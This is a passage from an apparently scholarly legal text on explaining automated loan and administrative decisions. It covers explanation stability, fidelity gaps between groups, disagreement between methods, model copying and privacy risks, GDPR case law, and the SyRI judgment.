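Some methods use random numbers, so repeated runs can explain the same decision differently. LIME generates its altered cases at random, and if it generates only a few, two runs on the same refusal may rank the features differently. Neither the applicant nor the model has changed between the runs, so she can't learn anything from the difference about why the lender refused her. The usual remedy is to generate more cases. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues gave LIME 3,000 altered cases per person, after checking that more would hardly change the result. For SHAP, on data with seven features, they covered all 128 combinations of features, so the result did not depend on random sampling.

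A lender could also fix the random numbers so that every run repeats the same draw. Its letters would then match, but they would still depend on an arbitrary draw.

### Like cases and like explanations

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues argue that truthfulness in law requires both stability, which they call robustness, and homogeneity. They also point out that the rule of law, one of the European Union's founding values, requires decision-makers to treat everyone equally. This requirement readily supports the argument that similar people should receive similar explanations.

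The argument fails if the model treats similar people differently. One version of the lender's model deducts five postcode points only from people with less than four years in their job. Suppose two applicants each earn 45, owe 6 and live in a penalised postcode, but one has been in her job for 3.9 years and the other for four. Only the first loses the five points. She scores 39.7 and the other scores 45, so the lender refuses her and approves the other. An explanation that gave the postcode nearly the same effect in both cases would be false for at least one of them.

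Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues allow exceptions for good reasons, such as different predictions. The exception also needs to cover some cases where the outcome is the same. If both applicants earned 38, they would score 32.7 and 38, and the lender would refuse both. Their data would be almost the same, but the postcode would have counted against only one of them.

Equal treatment is a requirement that applies to the decision, and the explanation should report how the lender actually treated each person. If a jump of five points for five more weeks in a job is unjustified, it is the refused applicant's best argument, and a stable explanation would hide it from her. Sharp limits can be justified, as with minimum ages in law, but a lender with a good reason for one should be able to defend it openly.

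People have stronger grounds for complaint when an explanation changes more than the model's output does. Subhash and colleagues report that some explanation methods allow this. Under the lender's original formula, the extra five weeks are worth 0.3 points and the postcode penalty is the same for everyone, so a method that found a large postcode effect for one applicant and none for the other would be at fault. Subhash and colleagues also warn that somebody could exploit such a method by making imperceptible changes to the input until they get the explanation they want. An authority has to run the model on both people's data and compare how much the output and the explanation change to tell whether the method is faulty or the model's output itself changes abruptly.

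### What stability costs in fidelity

The method of Tadesse and colleagues, which weighs fidelity against simplicity, can also account for stability by adding a penalty for the squared differences between explanations of similar cases.

A simplified version uses two applicants and the effect of one more year in the job. Both earn 47, owe 6 and live in a penalised postcode, and the model is again the one that drops the penalty at four years. The applicant with two years in her job scores 36, and another year would add 3 points. The applicant with three years scores 39, and another year would add 8. The method looks for the two effects a and b that minimise

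(a − 3)² + (b − 8)² + w × (a − b)²

where w is the importance of stability. If w is 0, the explanations are the true effects, 3 and 8. If w is 1, they are about 4.7 and 6.3, and if w is very large, they are both close to 5.5. The applicant with two years in her job would pay for the compromise. At w = 1, her explanation implies that another year will bring her to 40.7 and approval, but she will have only 39 and the lender will refuse her again.

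This conflict disappears with a linear model, because each year counts the same for everyone. For other models, some loss of fidelity may be acceptable. Tadesse and colleagues cite research by Nofshin and colleagues in which people who audited a model did better with faithful explanations, while people who reasoned about "what if" questions did better with stable ones. Stable explanations may capture the general trend better, so an authority that wants to find the four-year rule should prefer faithful explanations. An applicant usually has a "what if" question, but the general trend can mislead her if she is close to a threshold.

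### Why stable advice cannot always help

Stability also conflicts with recourse. Fokkema and colleagues proved this, and one of their examples is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast. (One of the researchers had struggled to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card.)

Let x be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person, in a suitable unit. The score is x², the website accepts a picture with a score of at least 1, and a user can change x by at most 1.

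| x now | Furthest up | Furthest down | Advice that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1, score 1.21 | −0.9, score 0.81 | Only "up" (lighten the background) |
| 0 | 1, score 1 | −1, score 1 | Either |
| −0.1 | 0.9, score 0.81 | −1.1, score 1.21 | Only "down" (darken the background) |

Likewise, for every rejected picture, only "up" works when x is above 0, and only "down" works when x is below 0. The advice can be written as a number that is positive for "up", negative for "down" and 0 for "change nothing". Stable advice must be continuous, meaning that it changes with x without jumping. Advice that is positive just above 0 and negative just below 0 can be continuous only if it is 0 at x = 0. The user there would be told to change nothing, although either change would get the picture accepted. So no continuous advice can help everyone who could be helped.

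Advice that helps everyone has to be discontinuous. Users at 0.01 and −0.01 have pictures that look the same but receive opposite instructions, and both instructions are correct.

The conflict arises when the limit on how far users can change x is at least 1 but less than 2. If the limit were 0.5, nobody with x between −0.5 and 0.5 could get a picture accepted, so the advice could pass gradually through 0 there without preventing any acceptance. If it were 2, "up" would work for every rejected picture, so everyone could receive that advice.

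The general theorem has mild conditions. One output must leave the person dissatisfied and another must satisfy her, and her satisfaction must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change. She can move only a limited distance, and the possible inputs must include a straight line, longer than that distance, along which she is free to move. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both be continuous and point to a successful change wherever one exists. The theorem also covers counterfactuals, because the difference between a person's data and the counterfactual is, like an attribution, a list of numbers, one for each feature.

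The theorem shows that such models exist, but not how common they are. Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem to occur in most models that are not very simple, including neural networks, decision trees and linear models with a squared feature. They also prove that it cannot occur if the person may make any change and the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. The accepted pictures do not form a convex set, because −1 and 1 are accepted but 0 is not.

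The lender's original formula meets this condition within one postcode. The smallest change that brings approval, measured by squared distance, always alters income, debt and years in the job in the proportions 1 to −2 to 3, so an applicant with a slightly lower score gets the same advice in slightly larger amounts. Fokkema and colleagues consider restricting models to such simple ones effective but unworkable in general. The restriction is more realistic in lending, where lenders have long used scorecards.

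Everyone close to x = 0 has a close match on the other side who gets the opposite advice. The problem therefore matters even though the advice jumps only at 0 itself, where hardly any picture will be.

A more promising solution is to give people several options. If users could change x by 1.5, everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 could choose between "up" and "down". As x changed, a user would gain or lose one option at a time, and users with nearly the same x would always share at least one. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest using more abstract features. In the example, "increase the contrast" is correct for every rejected picture, and users can work out whether to lighten or darken the background.

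If none of this is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would rather give up stability than recourse. That seems right for advice, because an instruction that doesn't work is of no use to the user at 0, even if it is consistent with the instructions given to the neighbours.

### Better explanations for some groups than for others

A method's average fidelity can hide lower fidelity for some groups. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this on four datasets. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, explained them with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate, and compared the average fidelity with that of the group with the lowest fidelity. The table shows the difference in percentage points for some combinations of dataset, model and explanation method.

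| Prediction and groups | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | Decision-tree surrogate, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, by sex | 0.8 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Law student passes the bar exam, by race | 2.0 | 21.4 | 11.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care, by sex | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends, by race | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The gaps between groups were small in most cases but very large in the law-school data, which had five groups, some of them small. The overall fidelity of the local explanations was above 85% throughout, so the average would not have revealed these gaps. The worst-served group was not always the minority, so an auditor has to check every group.

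SHAP had no gap when it used all the features. This is limited reassurance, because SHAP's contributions add up to the model's output for everybody, whether or not they divide that output sensibly among the features. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to some of the features. This matters because letters to applicants usually name only a few features.

Unequal fidelity can also mislead a regulator who uses a surrogate to judge whether a model is fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for them. In the earlier fairwashing example, the surrogate wrongly approved four of the 20 minority applicants, so its average error was 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 for them and 0 for the majority. The difference between these errors equals the gap of 20 percentage points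 that the surrogate hid.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this calculation. If the surrogate wrongly approved two minority applicants and wrongly refused two others, its approval rates would be correct even though it was wrong about four people. Similarly, in the income data, LIME's rate of agreement with the neural network differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women, but its average error differed by only 0.8. A regulator therefore needs the average error to assess the model and the rate of agreement to assess the explanations that individuals receive.

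Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps by retraining the explanation methods. Giving more weight to the cases LIME had got wrong narrowed the gap for the neural network on three of the four datasets, but left gaps of one or two points. Training the decision trees on equal numbers from each group did not help on most datasets. Making the neural network itself fairer usually reduced the gaps but did not remove them.

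They also simulated an admissions officer who relies on the explanations, and found that wider fidelity gaps led to less equal decisions. They took the simulation's figures for human behaviour from a study of a different task, and stress that the results need to be confirmed with real users.

If explanations are less faithful for one group of loan applicants, refused applicants in that group are more likely to contest reasons that the model did not use. A lender could make explanations equally faithful by making them worse for everyone else, which would help nobody. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to maximize fidelity for the worst-served group. A legal standard could similarly set a minimum level of fidelity for every group.

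### Methods that disagree about one decision

An applicant can also receive different reasons for the same refusal when two methods are used to explain it. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting in the applicant's favour. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the size of the numbers given to each feature, because the methods use different scales. They cared about whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs.

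Krishna and colleagues derived six measures from these answers. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those that hold the same position in both. Rank correlation compares the whole order of the features and ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

Even for the lender's original formula, the applicant's SHAP contributions can be uncorrelated with the formula's slopes, which some methods use as attributions. The table compares the two.

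| Feature | SHAP contribution | SHAP rank | Slope | Slope rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | −6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Income | −5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Penalised postcode | −4 | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| Debt | −2 | 4 | −2 | 3 |

For the top two features, the feature agreement is 0.5 and the rank agreement is 0. The rank correlation across all four features is also 0, and years in the job and income each have opposite signs in the two columns. Yet both columns are correct, because her three years count against her compared with the average of five, and another year would help her.

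Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on eight models and four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. The disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which have 20 features instead of seven, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regressions.

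Some of the disagreement between methods probably has the same cause as in the table. The plain slope agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes at nearby points, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the slope by the feature's value. But the methods that report slopes disagreed strongly with those that multiply them by a value or a distance. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods also disagree because complex models are harder to approximate, so the methods go wrong in different ways.

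They also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement between SHAP and another method, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. Many preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and many chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two proposed a measure such as fidelity. The sample is small, but nothing in the answers suggests a professional standard that a court could rely on.

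*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods disagree less about it, and makes the amount of disagreement adjustable. This could make a lender's explanations less confusing, but the lender would still have to test them, because methods can agree and still be wrong.

### Two experts in court

Suppose the applicant sues. The lender's expert uses SHAP and reports that employment and income counted most. The applicant's expert uses slopes and reports that postcode and employment counted most. Both experts are competent, and the judge can reproduce both lists.

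The judge should first ask what question each expert's method answers, and then which question he must decide under the law. The experts' disagreement does not mean that one of them must be wrong, or that nobody can know why the model refused her, and he should not simply choose the more plausible list. If the legal question is whether the refusal depended on the postcode, he cannot answer it from either list. Someone has to remove the postcode penalty and run the model again. The score is then 42, and the lender would have approved the loan.

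If the experts answered the same question and still disagree, the judge should ask for their settings, such as the baseline and the number of altered cases, and have them test their claims on the model that made the decision. The lender controls that model. If the lender refuses to allow the test, it should not benefit from the resulting uncertainty, and the judge could reasonably prefer the account less favourable to it.

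Testing cannot settle every disagreement. When the postcode penalty depends on the years in the job, for example, there is no single correct way to divide the points between the two factors. The judge can still establish that removing the penalty would have reversed the refusal. But if the law requires the principal reasons, somebody has to choose which comparison to use to determine them. American guidance leaves that choice to the lender, although a regulator could prescribe one comparison in advance.

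## Trade secrets and privacy as limits on disclosure

A judge can have the lender's model rerun only if the lender hands it over, and the lender may object. It might argue that the model is a trade secret, that a full explanation would reveal other people's data, or that applicants who know the rule will game it. These objections threaten different properties of an explanation.

| Reason for telling less | What the lender might do | What suffers |
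|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Leave out weights and thresholds | Coverage, and also fidelity if it blurs the figures it gives |
| Other people's data | Blur the explanation, or withhold comparable cases | Fidelity, and the applicant's ability to check it |
| Gaming | Leave out the changes that would bring approval | Actionability |

### Rebuilding the lender's formula

For a simple model, the worry about secrecy is justified. Suppose a competitor knows the lender's four features but not their weights, and obtains an applicant's letter. The applicant earns 45, owes 6, has been in her job for three years and lives in a penalised postcode. The lender told her that an income of 48, a debt of 4.5 or four years in the job would have been enough. These counterfactuals are exact, so each lies on the decision boundary, where an applicant only just gets the loan.

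The competitor can now work out most of the formula:

1. An extra 3 of income, 1.5 less debt and one more year in the job all close the same gap.
2. If a thousand of income counts as one point, a thousand of debt therefore costs two points and a year in the job earns three.
3. With an income of 48, the applicant would have had 48 − 12 + 9 = 45 points before any postcode penalty. In penalised postcodes, the lender therefore approves anyone who reaches 45.

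A letter to one other person is enough to work out the postcode penalty. A man in an unpenalised postcode earns 40, owes 6 and has been in his job for three years, and the lender tells him that an income of 43 would have been enough. His score at that income would be 43 − 12 + 9 = 40, so the penalty is five points.

The lender's rule consists of four weights and a threshold, but multiplying all five numbers by the same positive amount changes no decision. That leaves four unknowns, which four suitable boundary points determine. Four points with the same debt would not be suitable, because the competitor couldn't tell how much debt matters. The competitor would also have to find out which postcodes the lender penalises, which might take a letter from each postcode.

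An inexact counterfactual reveals much less. The applicant would have got the loan in an unpenalised postcode, but her score would have been 42, which is above the boundary. The competitor can infer only that the penalty is at least the three points she was short.

### Copying complex models

A neural network has too many parameters for this kind of arithmetic, but a competitor can train a copy. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained neural networks on three datasets and then acted as an attacker. They sent each network invented or borrowed cases, and trained a new network on the decision and counterfactual that the original returned for each case. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the original about other people when the attacker had realistic cases to send but did not know the network's design.

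| Data | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Decisions only, no counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American census data on income | 89% | 92% | 95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 89% | 90% | 93% | 85% (1,192 queries) |
| Taiwanese credit-card data | 97% | 98% | 98% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The last column sets a low standard, because on the income and credit-card data, the copies trained on decisions alone predicted the real outcomes only about as well as always guessing the more common one. But the copies trained with counterfactuals performed well in their own right. After 1,000 queries, the copy of the credit-card model predicted correctly for 80.4% of customers and the original for 80.7%, so a competitor would have lost almost no accuracy by using the copy.

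Knowing the original model's design hardly helped the attacker, but having realistic cases did. With cases drawn at random from all possible values, the copy of the income model reached only 84% to 86% after 1,000 queries. Copies also improved when the attacker received several counterfactuals for each case. Sending more counterfactuals, the most common remedy for their selectivity, therefore makes copying easier.

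Later work has made the attack more efficient and easier to predict. A copy trained on counterfactuals can misplace the boundary because it treats borderline approvals as typical ones. For example, a copy trained only on a refusal at 37 and an approval at 40 might put the threshold at 38.5 rather than 40. *DualCF* (2022) addresses this by also requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual, which here would be a refusal just below 40. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) derives how a copy's expected error depends on the number of counterfactuals. The result is exact for models with a convex boundary if each counterfactual is the nearest one, and holds with a certain probability for a common type of neural network.

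The evidence that copying is possible is strong, but the experiments don't show how often it would happen to a real lender, which sends one letter for each refused application and does not answer queries about invented people. A competitor would need a few hundred letters from different applicants, which a loan broker might collect in the normal course of business.

A campaign group might also pool explanations given to different people. Extrajournal's *CRIF verteidigt seine Auskünfte vor dem VwGH mit Baker McKenzie* (2026) reports that noyb is preparing a mass proceeding against the credit agency CRIF, using data that people have volunteered. In the lender's example, anyone who pooled the two letters could discover the postcode penalty, which neither recipient could have done alone, so the leak that worries the lender also allows others to audit it.

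Defences against copying are weak or have drawbacks. Aïvodji and colleagues discuss hidden marks that would identify a stolen model, but these are useless if the thief never lets outsiders query the copy. Companies can also watch for suspicious queries, but a few hundred ordinary-looking ones are hard to notice, especially if the attacker divides them among several accounts.

The lender could instead give less exact figures. If it rounded every income up to the next multiple of five, it would truthfully tell the applicant that 50 would have been enough, but she might then aim for an extra 5 of income when she needs only 3. The competitor would still learn that the real figure was above 45 and no higher than 50, and could narrow this range with more letters, so rounding would slow copying but not prevent it.

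### What explanations reveal about other people

An explanation can reveal another person's data through a comparison. Suppose a lender compares an applicant's income with the average for applicants in her postcode, and only one other person there has applied. If the average is 50 and she earns 45, she can work out that the other applicant earns 55. The lender can avoid this by using larger groups.

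Explanations can also leak information about the training data, and these leaks are harder to see. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studies whether an attacker could tell from an explanation that a particular person's record was in a model's training data. That fact can itself be sensitive, for example if a lender trained its model only on people who had fallen behind with repayments.

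Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the cases it learns from. Small changes to those cases then have little effect on the output, so the slopes there are small. The attacker measures how much the slopes vary between features, and guesses that the person was in the training data if the variation is low. (The attack would fail against the slopes of the lender's formula, which are 1, −2, 3 and −5 for everybody.)

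Shokri and colleagues ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets. Half the people or images in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Model's accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new cases | Did the attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Hospital stays in Texas | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Images in 10 categories | 93% | 53% | No |
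| Images in 100 categories | 97% | 29% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census data on income | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked where the model had nearly memorised its training data and each person had hundreds or thousands of features. It failed on images because the slopes varied too much from one picture to the next. On the patient and census data, none of the attacks did better than guessing. A loan application with a few dozen facts is more like the census data than the Texas records, which had 6,170 features, so most lenders could not cite this experiment as a reason to withhold an explanation. A lender whose model used thousands of features would have a stronger case for withholding one, although it could reduce the risk by training a model that memorised less.

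The attacker in the experiment could also submit anyone's record, whereas a person who requests an explanation under the GDPR asks about her own data and generally knows whether she has borrowed from the lender before.

Explanations that show influential training examples are much more dangerous. If the case being explained was in the training data, the explanation will often show that same case as the most influential example. Shokri and colleagues recovered almost entire datasets from such explanations when each record had many features. They also found that members of minorities were at high risk of exposure, because unusual cases tend to have more influence. *DeepLeak* (2026) lists attacks by other researchers, including some that infer a person's race or gender from an explanation or reconstruct their data from SHAP-type contributions. These attacks matter mainly when someone other than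 that person sees the explanation.

Protection can reduce fidelity. The attacks failed against SmoothGrad's averaged slopes, which Shokri and colleagues attribute to the method's use of unrealistic altered cases. The same weakness lets a dishonest company fool LIME. Another approach, differential privacy, adds random noise so that no single person's data can noticeably change the result. If noise changed the applicant's required income from 48 to 46, she might reach 46, apply again and score only 38. *DeepLeak* describes one method of this kind as accurate despite leaking little, so a good method may lose little fidelity, but a lender would have to measure the loss on its own model.

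### Applicants who game the rule

Lenders also fear that applicants will use an explanation to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Whether this is a good reason to withhold the explanation depends on what applicants would change.

| Change | New score | Effect on her chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| She pays off 1.5 of debt from her earnings | 40 | Probably improves it |
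| She pays off 1.5 with an unrecorded loan from her brother | 40 | None |
| She moves across the road into an unpenalised postcode | 42 | None |
| She stays in her job for another year | 40 | Depends on why long-serving employees repay more often |

The lender has no reason to prevent the repayment from earnings, since both sides gain from it. The last row is more difficult, because the advice helps if a steady job makes people able to repay, but reliable people may merely tend to stay in their jobs. In that case, an applicant who stays to improve their score is no safer a borrower than before, and the feature will predict less well as more people follow the advice.

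The argument about gaming is plausible, but it rests on people's incentives, and a lender can check it against its own records. Suppose 95 of every 100 borrowers who score 40 normally repay. If 94 of every 100 who reached 40 after receiving advice repay, gaming is not much of a problem. If only 85 do, the lender should find out which changes they made. It could then ask applicants to declare loans from relatives, which would deal with the brother's loan without hiding from other applicants that debt matters. If people can escape the postcode penalty by moving across the road, the penalty itself looks doubtful.

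The risk of gaming is also a weaker reason to withhold an explanation of a past refusal. If the lender has since replaced the model that refused an applicant, she can use the explanation to game the new model only where the two models are alike.

Wanting a better score does not make a request abusive. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Rules On GDPR Access Rights And Abuse Of Rights*, the Court of Justice decided in March 2026 that a company may refuse even a person's first access request if it proves abusive intent. The case concerned a man who signed up for an optician's newsletter, requested his data 13 days later and then claimed compensation. An applicant who asks why they were refused is not acting this way. A competitor who applied in order to copy the model would have a much weaker case.

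### The ruling on secrets and other people's data

The EU's directive on trade secrets protects information that is not generally known or readily accessible in the trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Austria's data protection law went further and generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret.

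In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule. The right of access is not absolute. Under the GDPR's preamble, it should not harm interests such as trade secrets, but those interests should not lead to a refusal of all information. A controller that considers information protected must therefore give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides whether the person may see all, part or none of it. Because EU law requires this weighing in each case, a member state can't fix the result in advance.

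The same procedure applies to other people's data. The expert in CK's case wanted her to receive a year of scores, most of them presumably about other people. The Vienna court asked whether these could go only to the authority or court, or to CK under pseudonyms. Pseudonyms would not protect people very well, since an age, a sex and an address are often enough to identify someone. An authority could avoid using real people's data by running the scoring rule on invented people, which would show how the rule works. But the doubt in CK's case was whether the company had actually been using the rule, and only real past scores can show that.

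Many explanations don't require weighing secrecy against disclosure. The Court endorsed guidelines under which a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, so a lender can often keep its formula secret and still explain a refusal. The conflict is greatest for simple models, because telling people how different data would have changed the result, as the Court suggested, can reveal the formula.

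### Austrian decisions since the ruling

In a March 2025 circular, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) told the credit agencies' trade body that an agency that claims a business secret must, where necessary, make the information available to the authority so that the authority can weigh the interests involved.

The authority then decided a complaint about an energy supplier and the credit agency KSV1870. In October 2023 a man had applied for an energy contract through an intermediary. Within a minute he received a welcome message and then a refusal because of his credit rating. The agency argued that its calculation method was a trade secret and that it owed him only a description of the principle. When the authority asked whether the agency wanted to add anything in light of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the agency replied that it had already explained the logic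 precisely while protecting its secrets.

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) disagreed, and gave both companies four weeks to provide a proper explanation. They had to disclose which of his data went into the score and by what mathematical and statistical principles, how each input affected the result, and what the score could mean for a contract, all in terms that an average person would understand. The order did not list the formula itself among these requirements. (After the man had threatened to sue over incorrect data, the agency had reviewed his score by hand and improved it, which suggests that contesting a score can be worthwhile.)

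Austria's Supreme Administrative Court seems to have been more protective of secrets in a case between CRIF and noyb. According to CRIF, as reported by Extrajournal, the court held in March 2026 that the weighing of interests can protect details such as partial scores or components of a calculation model if somebody could infer the protected method from them. CRIF won the case and may be describing it favourably.

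The two decisions are compatible, at least on that account. The invented customer has ratings of 30 for age, 90 for address and 90 for time at that address. These ratings are partial scores, so the agency might be allowed to withhold them. It could still help her understand the result, without enabling her to recalculate it, by telling her that her age had lowered her score considerably and that the other two factors had raised it.

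In June 2026 the same court, the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026), limited who can demand an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court thought it sufficient that the score could influence such companies' decisions. The Supreme Administrative Court set this ruling aside because the lower court had not established that an automated decision had actually affected him. This makes it harder to use the right of access to copy a model, since nobody can demand explanations of hypothetical cases. It also means that a person who suspects an agency of rating her unfairly has to wait until the rating harms her before she can demand an explanation.

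### What the applicant can still argue

Giving a judge full disclosure and the applicant a short explanation works well for catching false explanations, because the judge can compare the explanation with the model, which the applicant could not do. It works less well for arguments that depend on something the applicant knows and the judge does not. Suppose a lender penalises an applicant for her postcode because many tenants of an old housing block there failed to repay, and the block has since been demolished. The judge sees repayment figures that support the penalty. The applicant could tell the judge that the figures are out of date, but only if she knows that her postcode affected the decision.

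The Vienna court anticipated this difficulty and asked what a person must receive even when the rest of the information goes only to a judge. It proposed a minimum that included her input data, how those data influenced the rating and the reason for her particular result. The Court of Justice did not adopt a fixed minimum, so she can't be sure in advance how much she will see.

A sensible way to strike the balance would be to compare how useful each piece of information is to a refused loan applicant and to a competitor. To contest the refusal, she mostly needs to know that her postcode counted against her and that she would otherwise have got the loan. A competitor learns from this only that the postcode penalty is at least as large as the amount by which she fell short. The exact income that would have been enough reveals more about the formula, and she needs it mainly to plan a new application.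 Protecting the formula therefore restricts advice on reapplying more than it restricts the reasons for the refusal, provided the lender has to name every feature that counted.

If the exact weights are in dispute, her lawyer or an expert could inspect them under a duty of confidentiality. The directive on trade secrets allows something similar in lawsuits over stolen secrets. A court may restrict access to a few people, who must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyer. It would be odd to give a refused applicant less access than someone accused of stealing trade secrets. But the directive's rule doesn't apply directly to requests under the GDPR, and her lawyer would be arguing partly from material he could not discuss with her.

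Disclosure to an authority may also leave the person unable to see the material later. *Bavaria's data watchdog faces November 5 EU ruling on access requests* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Bavarian law that bars all access to the data protection regulator's files. A court in Ansbach considers the ban disproportionate, and the Court of Justice was due to rule on it on 5 November 2026.

Many cases will never reach an authority. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to prepare a simple explanation in advance, in the hope of not having to disclose technical details. That is good advice if the explanation is true and names everything that mattered. If it leaves out the postcode, the applicant will probably accept it, and nobody will ask to see the model. Applicants who do complain may wait a long time. More than five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the Court of Justice's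 ruling.

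## Explanation and legal justification

Suppose a judge has seen the lender's model and confirmed that the postcode took five points off the applicant's score. The judge can now explain the refusal but still has to decide whether the refusal was lawful, which is a question of justification.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues trace the difference between explanation and justification to a philosophical distinction between three kinds of reason. A normative reason counts in favour of an action and so helps make it right. A motivating reason is the consideration somebody acted on, as they saw it at the time. An explanatory reason is a fact that brought the action about.

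If a loan officer refuses a man a loan because she believes he has been in his job for only a year, that belief is her motivating reason, even if he has really been there for five. The explanatory reasons include the outdated credit report that misled her. Whether a short time in a job is a good ground for refusing a loan is a question about normative reasons, which studying the officer cannot answer.

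A model has no beliefs, so an explanation of its output can give only explanatory reasons. Any motivating reasons belong to the people who chose the features and the threshold. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues count both kinds of reasons as explanation in the legal sense and reserve the term "justification" for normative reasons.

### A true explanation and a good reason

Suppose a city runs a loan scheme for its residents and scores them with the lender's formula. The scheme's rules let the city refuse anyone it judges unlikely to repay based on income, debts and employment. The rules also bar anyone who has received a loan from the city in the past year. The applicant scores 37, and the city refuses her.

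The city could send her the whole formula with her figures filled in, and tell her that she would have scored 42 without the postcode penalty. This explanation would have perfect fidelity. But the rules don't mention addresses, so the refusal is unlawful however accurately the city explains it. The explanation would even be her best evidence against the city. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes a similar case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities' model was twice as likely to flag someone as a possible fraudster if they had dual nationality. A faithful account of the model would have exposed this bias without justifying it.

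Now suppose the applicant complains, and the city's lawyer notices that she received a small loan from the city ten months ago. The model never checked for this. The lawyer writes to her that the one-year bar required the refusal. This is a sound normative reason, and a court might well let the refusal stand, since the bar left the city no choice. But it is a false account of what happened. If she believes it, she will wait two months and apply again, and the model will refuse her with a score of 37.5.

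A decision can have a true explanation of how it came about or a good justification without having the other. An authority that must give its real reasons needs both.

### What public authorities owe

According to Bibal and colleagues, public authorities always have to give reasons for their decisions, but a private company has to explain a decision only where a particular law requires it. They also point out that people can't switch to a different administration the way a dissatisfied customer can switch banks.

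Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". Its wording covers the Union's own institutions and agencies. National laws, such as a Belgian act of 1991 on administrative decisions, impose similar duties on national authorities. Under this duty, an authority must state clearly and precisely all the factual and legal grounds on which it actually based its decision. In the city's case, the applicant's debt of 6 is a factual ground, and the rule about people who are unlikely to repay is a legal one.

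The more freedom an authority had in making a decision, the more it has to write to justify it. To apply the one-year bar, the city need only state when she received her last loan. Finding her "unlikely to repay" requires judgment, so the city has to show how it reached that conclusion. An authority may also have to give a contrastive explanation, as in the earlier example of a public contract.

France has added rules specifically for algorithms. *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (Journal officiel, 2017) lists what an authority must disclose on request about an algorithm's part in a decision, as described earlier. The authority must provide this information in an intelligible form, but may withhold secrets that the law protects.

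Few people would make such a request if they didn't know that an algorithm was involved, so French law obliges the authority to mention the algorithm in the decision itself. Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision without this mention has been void, according to Etalab (2020), the French government's open-data office. The Senate added the duty to the original bill against the government's wishes, as Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) recount in *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*. Another provision requires the authority to understand and control its algorithm, including later changes to it, well enough to explain in detail how the algorithm handled the person's case.

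These are some of the most demanding disclosure rules anywhere, but they seem to work badly. Ducros and colleagues asked for information about 14 algorithms used by public bodies and companies, from a metro turnstile to a system that estimates the risk of tax fraud. They received six answers on the substance, five of which were refusals. Only the public employment service disclosed anything. It sent the source code of a program that prioritises jobseekers' emails. Fourteen requests are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result gives little reason to expect that an ordinary applicant would succeed.

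Even a full answer would contain mostly explanation and little legal justification. The applicant would learn that her postcode had a weight of −5, but the French list does not include the legal ground for using postcodes. She would have to look for that in the city's statement of reasons.

### The SyRI judgment

The Hague District Court's judgment *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020) concerned Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Dutch law allowed public bodies to combine up to 17 categories of data about people and compare them with a secret risk model. According to the government, the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones. People whose points reached a threshold became potential hits. After analysts had reviewed the hits, the system could produce a risk report on a person. The report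 stayed in a register for up to two years, and the law didn't require anyone to tell the person about it.

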